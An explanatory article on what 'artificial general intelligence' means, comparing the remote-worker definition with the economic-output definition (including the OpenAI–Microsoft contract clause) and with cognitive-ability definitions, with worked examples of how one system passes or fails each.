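# AGI defined as AI that can do any remote job, and how it differs from superintelligence

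## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and why is it disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning, planning and writing. Several AI companies name it as their goal. Researchers roughly agree on this definition but on little else about the term, because it leaves open which tasks count, which people set the standard and what it would take to match them.

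Under one definition, known as the remote-worker definition, an AI is an AGI if it can do any job that a person could do entirely through a computer. Superintelligence usually means more capable AI that far surpasses the best humans, or large groups of them, in virtually all cognitive fields.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, an R&D World article from earlier that year, suggests what each man meant. For Brockman, AGI could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer,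 though with uneven results. For Huang, it could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such AIs building Nvidia at zero. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, profiled in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Because their definitions differ, the three could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it is an AGI.

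### Narrow and general AI

A chess program is the standard example of narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and Stockfish, a later program stronger than any human player, choose chess moves and can do nothing else, such as draft a letter or add up a restaurant bill. A general system would solve problems "in a non-domain-restricted way", as a person can. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes that phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

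Breadth and skill are separate dimensions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which has superhuman skill but no breadth, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a grid on the same idea in 2023, with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of skill. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, Deep Blue is in the narrow column at the level of the top one percent of skilled adults, and Stockfish is in the same column at a level above all humans. The grid puts early chatbots in the general column at the lowest level, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as broad but inconsistent, and about as capable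 as unskilled people.

A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it act. Given a goal, the agent takes a step, such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result, and chooses the next step until the work is finished.

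Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of requests, because predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. On that basis, he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet first; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better. The two are partly addressing different questions, since Agüera y Arcas is concerned with how many kinds of task a model can attempt and Bach with how efficiently it learns.

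"General" has several meanings. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of generality in machine learning. These include the variety of tasks a system can do, its capacity to learn any task rather than do many preset ones, and its performance on material that was not in its training. Some researchers also reject dividing AI into just two categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel for five levels of generality, the highest of which is a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks.

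### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious unless the application required it. Gubrud was already judging AI by whether it could replace people at work, and he included work away from a desk.

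The name spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

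The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a chess machine like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel had doubts about his own term too. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, and "intelligence" is so poorly defined that Legg and a co-author once collected more than seventy definitions of it.

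The people who adopted the name were a minority who wanted the field to return to its original ambition after the disappointments of the 1990s. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in that decade was considered "a nutcase". This minority expected AGI to lead to superintelligence but distinguished between the two. Later users often conflate them. Agüera y Arcas says many people now use "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities.

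### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with, what conditions it must perform under, and whether it must actually be doing the work or only be able to do it.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to record invoices, reconcile bank statements and prepare tax returns. It does this about as well as an average accountant, at a tenth of the cost, but it cannot walk through the warehouse to check the stock. A senior accountant spends an hour a day correcting its work. Suppose also that the law requires a licensed person to take charge of the accounts and sign them. Does the AI match a human accountant?

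Definitions of AGI differ over which tasks a system must be able to do. A system that can do an accountant's computer work but can't visit a warehouse would pass if only the computer work counts, but fail if the whole job does. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers core mental abilities and leaves out physical skills and specialised, economically valuable knowledge, so much of what makes an accountant worth hiring would not affect the score. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both kinds of restriction, arguing that a definition limited to valuable work or cognitive tasks is not general. That seems right as a point about the word, but Goertzel had conceded it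 long before, and nobody could test a system against an unlimited list of tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ on which people the AI must match. A system that keeps up with the average accountant may be far behind a specialist who handles the taxes of a merger across four countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes definitions with each standard. One describes machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and another describes AI that equals or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

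*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated individual as its standard, and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such individuals. No single person is a good accountant, radiologist and patent lawyer. An AI that had to match each of them in their own field would therefore have a broader range of skills than any living person, even if it surpassed nobody in any one field.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human" names no definite comparison group, that people fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, and that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" with no formal content. This is a good reason to specify which humans are meant, but a weaker reason to stop comparing, since employers routinely compare candidates for the same job without a formal theory of intelligence.

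Definitions of AGI also differ on the conditions under which a system must do the work. The system in this example is cheap. If it cost ten times an accountant's salary, it would still show that a machine can do the work, but no company would buy it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on breadth of tasks because they "count outputs without counting costs". The system also needs an hour of correction a day, about what a new graduate might need, so it qualifies under a definition that allows ordinary supervision but not under one that requires full autonomy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reserves the term for AI that can handle complex projects lasting months, which is much harder than finishing a tax return in one sitting.

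Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must actually be used for work or only be able to do it. An AI accountant might do all the work correctly and still be legally barred from holding the job. *Defining AI Agents* argues that deployment should not be a criterion of AGI, because legal, ethical and safety constraints can keep a capable system out of use. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment, and both from any transformation of society. Other definitions rely on economic effect. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and growth of 10% in world output. Profits and growth are on the public record, whereas Sarma and colleagues concede that it is uncertain whether a controlled evaluation can settle that a capability exists. It is probably sensible to treat paid use as evidence of ability but leave it out of the definition, because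 a change in licensing law can affect whether a system is used without changing what it can do.

Four choices with two options each give sixteen possible definitions of "matches a human accountant". The system in the story meets only the one that takes the lenient option every time, so the same system passes or fails depending on which definition is used.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term makes people seem to share a goal when they don't. They add that the disagreement is also about values, because measuring AI by economically valuable work involves a judgement about what matters. They want researchers to replace AGI as the field's guiding aim with several specific goals. Stating the four choices openly removes much of the illusion, but someone still has to explain why paid work is the right measure.

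### Tasks, occupations and knowledge work

A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement. An occupation is the set of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that one worker has. A company's accountant reconciles bank statements, but also notices when a supplier's invoices look odd, knows whom to ask about them, remembers what the auditor said last year, and answers for any mistakes.

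AGI and superintelligence are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, describe "high-level machine intelligence" in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in a later chapter as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A machine could meet the second standard without meeting the first. A machine that outperformed people at 90% of tasks could still be unable to do any job, if every job included some of the remaining 10%.

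Errors also add up over a job, so scores on single tasks can overstate how well an AI would do the whole job. Say that closing the month's books takes 20 steps, and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the AI has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting every step right. A worker who notices and fixes mistakes along the way will do much better, which is one reason employers value people who check their own work.

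Knowledge work is paid work that produces information, decisions or communication rather than physical change. An accountant does knowledge work, a plumber mostly does not, and a doctor does some of each, such as reading scans and setting bones. METR uses the phrase "non-physical work" for much the same category, and its examples include software development, legal analysis, finance, clinical diagnosis, marketing and the creative arts. Knowledge work is a wider category than remote work because it includes jobs done in person. A primary-school teacher, for example, produces almost entirely communication and decisions, but schools organise the job around a classroom, so an AI could meet the remote-worker definition without being able to do it.

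## What exactly does the remote-worker definition require?

The remote-worker definition has no official wording. People have been rewriting it since 2005, and the versions differ on how many jobs the AI must be able to do, whose performance it must match, and how much it may cost.

### From the employment test to the remote coworker

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a text conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces 22 jobs that Nilsson took from an American job bank as examples. The list includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's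 helper and home health aide, so his test went well beyond remote work. Nilsson expected some colleagues to call it far too difficult, and he would ask them what else human-level AI could mean, since "humans do all of those things".

Nilsson's employment test requires only that people be able to automate the jobs, not that they have done so. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he relaxed his first formulation to this one, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. MIRI ranked the employment test as apparently the hardest of four tests for AGI. The other three were fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree. MIRI also suggested running the employment test by listing the economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each.

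Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a version of the definition limited to remote work when the investor Reid Hoffman interviewed him at a summit, which Greylock's *AI for the Next Era* dates to August 2022. According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the recording, Altman equated AGI with a median human whom you could hire as a coworker and who could do anything you would be happy to have a remote coworker do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* later attributed the remark to a magazine interview, which makes it look more recent than it is. Altman counted learning to be a doctor or a coder among the things this coworker could do. The median adult knows no medicine, so "median human" has to cover what such a person could learn as well as what they already know.

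The 99% figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues. They wanted a question precise enough to show where three forecasters disagreed, so they chose the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The wording came from slides by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate was 13 years away, compared with four for Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and 40 for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. The words "able to replace" make this a test of capability, as Nilsson's was, and "current" limits it to jobs that existed in 2023.

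Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focused more on how an employer would use the system. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps such as a model's lack of tools, would turn chatbots into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements". Another leap in ability could then produce models that are as smart as PhDs or experts and work beside people as coworkers. In *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Oscar describes the idea as a substitute for a remote worker rather than just a much smarter ChatGPT.

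A drop-in remote worker is an AI that an employer can hire, brief and manage like a remote colleague, without rebuilding the work around it. A drop-in accountant, for example, would get a login, a handbook and a call with the manager, then start on the invoices. Ordinary accounting software doesn't qualify, because the company has to put its records into the software's format and somebody has to operate it.

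Aschenbrenner's phrase doesn't specify how cheap or fast such a worker must be. A market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, uses the drop-in remote worker as its standard for AGI. Under its rules, a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person does not count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, could count if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone.

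A participant in the market posted further criteria, which the language model Claude had drafted. The AI would have to work from a job description, take part in meetings, learn the company's terms and processes from a handbook, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and complete at least 90% of its assigned tasks with no more supervision than an average worker in the role. Although these criteria are strict about how well the AI fits into a workplace, they require only three kinds of knowledge work. The market's creator wondered about a simpler criterion, such as whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI.

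In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng turned the idea back into an exam, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate, an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take real calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

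Ng keeps the work secret because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test they can see in advance. But he does not specify how many different jobs a judge must try. If an AI learned call-centre work in two days, it would have passed a hard test of that job, but nobody would yet know whether it could do the work of an actuary.

### The most exact version

The most exact wording comes from a survey. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute gave its panel a definition of AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets these conditions:

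- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the professional at the 90th percentile, meaning someone better than nine in ten people in that occupation, with 2025 as the base year for human performance.
- It can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that those professionals perform.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

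The AI must meet the standard in every occupation the definition covers, so one that beat nine in ten lawyers, programmers, analysts and editors, but only seven in ten interpreters, would fail. The standard is less strict within an occupation. In a job with 20 equally important tasks, the AI could be hopeless at two and still qualify. "Primarily non-physical" occupations also include some that aren't fully remote, such as classroom teaching.

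The cost condition covers inference, which is the computing needed to run a finished model, but not the pay of people who check the model's work. Suppose one system costs 4.5 times a worker's pay to run and needs two people at the same pay to correct it, while another costs 5.5 times as much as the worker and needs nobody. Only the first system meets the condition, even though its total cost is higher, at 6.5 times the worker's pay compared with 5.5.

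Even this wording leaves room for argument. The institute asked its panel for the chance that more than half the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so the answer depends on a vote rather than a measurement. A footnote on the same page paraphrases the definition as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile but is less precise about the share of tasks.

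### The versions clause by clause

A dash in the table means the version sets no requirement. The drop-in column combines Aschenbrenner's description with the rules of the Manifold market.

| Clause | Nilsson, 2005 | Altman, 2022 | Habryka and colleagues, 2023 | Drop-in worker (Aschenbrenner, Manifold) | Ng, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | All ordinary jobs; progress is the fraction done | Anything a remote coworker might do | 99% of fully remote jobs | — | Any computer work the judge chooses | Every primarily non-physical occupation; 90% of tasks in each |
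| Comparison group | Acceptable work | Median human | Whoever holds the job | Expert coworker | Skilled professional | 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | — | — | — | Low enough, given its speed, to be worth using instead of a person | — | At most five times human labour |
| Speed | — | — | — | May offset cost | — | — |
| Onboarding and supervision | — | Like a coworker's | — | Like a remote colleague's | Training period and feedback | — |
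| Learning on the job | — | Can learn a profession | — | Only in a participant's proposal | Part of the test | — |
| Date of the job list | — | — | 2023 | — | — | 2025, for human performance |

The two versions of the definition that give exact percentages don't cover onboarding, supervision or learning, and the versions that describe a worker's first week include almost no numbers. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches. A combined definition would be hard to meet, because an AI could know as much about accountancy as an expert and still be useless to a company if it couldn't learn the conventions used in the company's records.

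In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He leaves onboarding out of this definition. Instead, he counts onboarding an AI and training it for a specific use as part of the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI and the point when AI actually does even half of those jobs. So an AI that needs six months of adjustment at each company could be an AGI by Alexander's definition, but it wouldn't be a drop-in remote worker. Some adjustment is fair, since new employees need it too, but if engineers have to write special software for every employer, it becomes hard to say that the AI is doing the job and not the engineers.

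The versions also differ on whether one system has to do everything. Habryka and colleagues wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, so a thousand specialised programs could meet the definition together. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a single system. In 2013, MIRI explained why this matters using an imaginary "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs of the day. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. People's abilities are uneven too, but MIRI did not count the bundle as general because it wouldn't necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. An employer might not care, as long as some program in the bundle could do the job.

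METR's definition requires AI to do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and it is the only one of these definitions with a clause on months-long projects. Without such a clause, somebody could split a job into short pieces and show that the AI does each one well, but never test whether it can keep track of a project over several months.

A cost requirement can be stricter than any of the conditions in the table. *2022 was the year AGI arrived* quotes a standard from an online discussion, under which AI running on $10 an hour of hardware would have to beat hiring a remote human for every task. The person who proposed the standard thought AI would meet it only long after AI was driving most technical progress in software, hardware and robotics. He also noticed that a system could fail the standard simply because demand had pushed up the price of computing, regardless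 of what the system can do.

### Why the date of the job list matters

Work changes as AI takes over parts of it. A shop that used to pay a freelancer to translate its website may now try a chatbot first. If the result is good enough, the freelance job disappears, and the translation jobs that remain are the ones the chatbot does badly. If the definition always uses the current list of jobs, AI could improve every year without getting any closer to doing all of them.

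Suppose there are 100 kinds of remote job in 2025. By 2030 AI can do 60 of them and employers no longer hire people for those, but people have moved into 30 new kinds of job that AI can't do. The AI can do 60% of the jobs on the 2025 list but none on the 2030 list, which consists of the 40 remaining old jobs and the 30 new ones.

Now suppose AI masters the remaining 40 old jobs. It can then do every job on the 2025 list, so it meets a definition tied to that date, yet people still earn their living in 30 new kinds of remote job. A fixed date keeps the target from moving, but meeting the definition no longer implies that employers can do without remote workers.

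Workers change as well as jobs. An accountant with a good AI assistant gets more work done than one without, so comparing an AI with professionals working at the time may mean comparing it with people who use that same AI. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids most of this problem by using professionals' performance in 2025 as the baseline. But some professionals already used chatbots that year, and the wording leaves unclear whether the chatbots' help counts.

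A fixed date also makes the comparison harder as time passes. By 2040 hardly anyone will do accountancy the way people did in 2025, so testers will need good records of what accountants produced in 2025 and how long it took them. Nilsson's buggy-whip example has the same problem, since it is hard to test whether a machine matches the workers in a trade that no longer has any.

### One system, several verdicts

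Imagine a system that can do 95% of the tasks in every remote job, as well as the median worker in that job, at eight times the worker's cost. Assume it does equally well on the non-physical tasks in jobs that people do in person.

The system probably passes Altman's version because its work is good enough, cost isn't a criterion, and most managers would be content with a coworker who had to turn down one task in 20. It fails Nilsson's full test because it can't wash dishes, although it would score well on the office jobs in his list.

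A system that can do 95% of the tasks in every job fails the 2023 version, which requires it to replace 99% of jobs. If replacing a job means doing all of it, the system replaces none, because every job includes something it can't do. Employers could instead pool the leftover work. If all tasks take equally long, the 5% left over from each of 100 jobs adds up to five full-time jobs, so the system replaces 95% of jobs, which is still too few. Alexander's threshold is 90%, so the system meets it if employers pool the leftover work and fails if they don't.

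For the Manifold market, the answer depends on the system's speed. If it cost eight times as much as a person and worked at an ordinary pace, nobody would choose it. If it finished a week's work in an hour, some employers would pay for it, and the market's creator would have to decide whether there were enough of them.

The result of Ng's test depends heavily on the judge. If a system can do 95% of tasks, a judge who picks ten at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one it can't do (1 − 0.95^10). The system also has to convince the judge that its median work is as good as a skilled human's.

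The Forecasting Research Institute's version is the clearest case. The system can attempt enough of the tasks, but it fails because its work is only of median quality and it costs more than five times as much as a person. If the price of computing halved, its cost would fall to four times a worker's and it would meet the cost condition without any change in its abilities, though it would still fail on quality.

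### Why most of the tasks are not the job

The imaginary system above can never do one in every 20 tasks, but an AI could also be able to do every task and still get some wrong. The AI that closed the month's books in the previous section had a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, so it got them all right only about 36% of the time. To get them all right 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

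The criteria on the Manifold market set a success rate of 90% per task. At that rate, an AI would complete 20 tasks in a row without a failure about 12% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Kokotajlo argued in the 2023 debate that progress would come less from never making errors than from noticing them and recovering. If the AI in the example caught and fixed four out of five of its mistakes, it would get each task right 99% of the time and the whole job right about 82% of the time. Cotra agreed that progress would come from coping with errors, and doubted only that AI would be good enough at it within four years.

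People make mistakes too, so the AI's success rate for the whole job should be compared with the human rate. If human accountants also closed the books without an error only 36% of the time, the AI would match them. The arithmetic also matters less when tasks don't depend on each other. A translator who gets one letter wrong has still translated the other 19, whereas a wrong opening balance spoils everything that comes after it.

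Checking an AI's work doesn't help with a task the AI can't do at all. If an AI can reconcile accounts but can't get an explanation out of a reluctant supplier, the job still needs a person to call the supplier. Fortune (June 2023) reported Altman's view that AI was, for now, good at tasks but bad at jobs. Similarly, the title question of *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on how to judge human-level AI, replaces whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

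### The objection that no human could pass

No living person could do every remote job. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* uses facts like this as an objection. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost all of them fail does not capture the intended idea.

The essay criticizes definitions that require an AI to do anything any human can do on a computer. Because people differ so much, this amounts to requiring the abilities of a genius, even though it sounds like ordinary human ability. AGI then seems far away because AI hasn't reached a level that almost no person has reached. The essay would reserve "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

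The usual reply is that the remote-worker definition compares the AI with the people who do each job, not with an imaginary person who does every job. The AI has to do accounting as well as accountants do and animation as well as animators do. Nilsson's remark that humans do all of those things was true of humans as a group, and employers hire from that group.

Even on this reply, the AI needs a wider range of skills than any individual has. MIRI conceded in 2013 that this was a bit "unfair", but thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a whole lifetime to train for each one. A machine that never sleeps and has a near-perfect memory could presumably train much faster. Expecting more range from software also makes practical sense, because a company can run one copy of an AI as an accountant and another as an animator, whereas a person usually has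 time for only one or two careers.

The objection that the bar excludes most humans has more force when it concerns how good the AI must be at each job. The Forecasting Research Institute's version sets the bar at the 90th percentile of workers in each job, which nine in ten workers don't reach even in their own occupation, so the objection is fair against it. It doesn't apply to a version that uses the median, which about half of all workers meet in their own occupation.

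One reader of the essay suggested a compromise, in which AGI would do every computer task as well as a median human with a month's training. He pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The essay's author preferred "appropriate training", since nobody can know an organisation's internal procedures before arriving there. That standard works well for internal procedures but less well for actuarial work, because the training takes years and it is very unclear whether the median person would ever finish it.

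Another reader took the opposite view, that a definition is bad if it includes most humans. This reader argued that the interesting things humanity does come from abilities most people lack, and that for years the warnings about AGI concerned machines with those abilities. The better definition depends on what the word is used for. The lower bar suits someone who wants to know whether a machine has the kind of intelligence ordinary people have. An employer deciding whether to hire an actuary will compare the AI with other actuaries, so it doesn't matter to them that most people couldn't do the job either.

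## How does it compare with other definitions of AGI?

The remote-worker definition suits an employer who needs to know whether an AI can do a particular job, such as an actuary's. Other definitions measure economic output, for example to decide when a contract ends. Some measure cognitive ability, to find out which mental abilities a machine lacks, or learning, to tell fast learning apart from heavy training. Any of these can give a different result from the remote-worker definition for the same system.

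### Economic output

The best-known alternative is in OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 and was still on the company's website, unchanged, in August 2026. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the remote-worker definition, this judges AI by the work it can do. However, it covers most work, with no exception for physical work, whereas the remote-worker definition covers nearly all remote work. OpenAI's definition also requires AI to do better than people, not just equal them.

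The word "most" is ambiguous. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 earn $200,000 a year and 60 earn $50,000. An AI that outperforms only the 40 well-paid workers can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for about 73% of all pay. It meets the definition if "most" refers to the value of the work, but not if it refers to the number of jobs.

The charter and the remote-worker definition can disagree. Suppose remote work made up 40% of the value of all work, and an AI could do all of it better than people. The AI would meet the remote-worker definition but not the charter's, because people would still be better at more than half of all valuable work. A different AI might control robots well and outperform people at 60% of all work by value, yet be very bad at interpreting a conversation or running a call centre. It would be an AGI only under the charter's definition.

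OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise depends on the definition of AGI, because someone has to judge how close a rival is to building it. The charter defines AGI in eleven words and names no test or judge.

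One argument for defining AGI by economic output is that output is hard to fake. A developer can tune a model to a set of exam questions, but a company that keeps paying for an AI's work has checked that work itself, including the parts that no examiner thought to test. Economic measures also relate directly to how much AGI will change people's lives, which is what most people want to know about it. METR traces the standard of 10% growth in world output to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. It also lists a related concept, "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

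### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their agreement contained a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. They therefore needed a definition of AGI that could settle a dispute over a great deal of money.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that in 2019 OpenAI said only that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The two companies made a more exact agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. The news site The Information obtained details of it in December 2024. According to the documents it described, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition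 of AGI is maximum returns* adds that this supplemented the familiar standard of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The figure makes some sense as a contract term, because it presumably protected Microsoft from losing access before its return was within reach. But it still left room for dispute. The systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, and somebody would have had to judge that capability before the money came in.

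The $100 billion profit criterion works badly as a definition of AGI because profit depends on competition as well as capability. If three companies released AIs that could do every remote job, a price war might leave them all with almost no profit, so AI would meet the remote-worker definition but not the profit threshold. A company could also earn $100 billion from advertisements in a chatbot that couldn't do every remote job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the profit criterion "a stark departure" from OpenAI's public definition, and doubt that an emphasis on profits leads to the most useful products.

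In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The verdict mattered much less than before, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. Confirmation by the panel would still end revenue sharing, and it would end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods if it came before 2030. The announcement did not say what definition the panel would apply. In a February 2026 joint statement, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

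OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement again two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a licence through 2032 but lose its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the words about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

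The Irish Times described the abandoned clause in the charter's words and did not mention the profit threshold, so published accounts disagree about what the old definition was. Calendar dates and a cap on payments have replaced the clause. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published that April focused less on AGI and more on power and present-day concerns than the charter did.

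### Cognitive ability

If an AI fails as an accountant, its employer learns that it can't do the job but may not know why. The AI might reason badly, forget instructions or misread what a client wants. Psychologists have spent more than a century designing tests that measure abilities like these separately in people, and several definitions of AGI apply the same approach to machines.

Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" is halfway between a test of work and a test of the mind. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed it in 2023, as the grid of narrow and general systems described in the first section. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to enter the general column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives the thresholds for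 the rows. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" AGI at the 90th and a "virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while a system at the top level outperforms every human.

Levels have an advantage over a single threshold because people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may still agree that it performs better than half of skilled adults and worse than the top tenth. Since the percentiles refer to skilled adults, the scheme is also similar to the remote-worker definition, which compares an AI's accounting with that of accountants.

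A system can still meet one definition and not the other. An AI that matched the median skilled adult on 80% of non-physical tasks would plausibly count as a competent AGI, since 80% is "most", but the missing 20% could still keep it from doing any whole job. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel make a related criticism, that the grid has five gradations of performance but treats generality as either narrow or general. A system that can do 60% of tasks and one that can do 99% might therefore occupy the same cell, although an employer would find them very different.

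In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure cognitive abilities directly. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or mouse clicks), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

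Testers would give the AI many tasks for each of ten faculties, using questions that its developers have not seen and that an outside party has checked. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The AI's result on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it beats, and there would be no overall score. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

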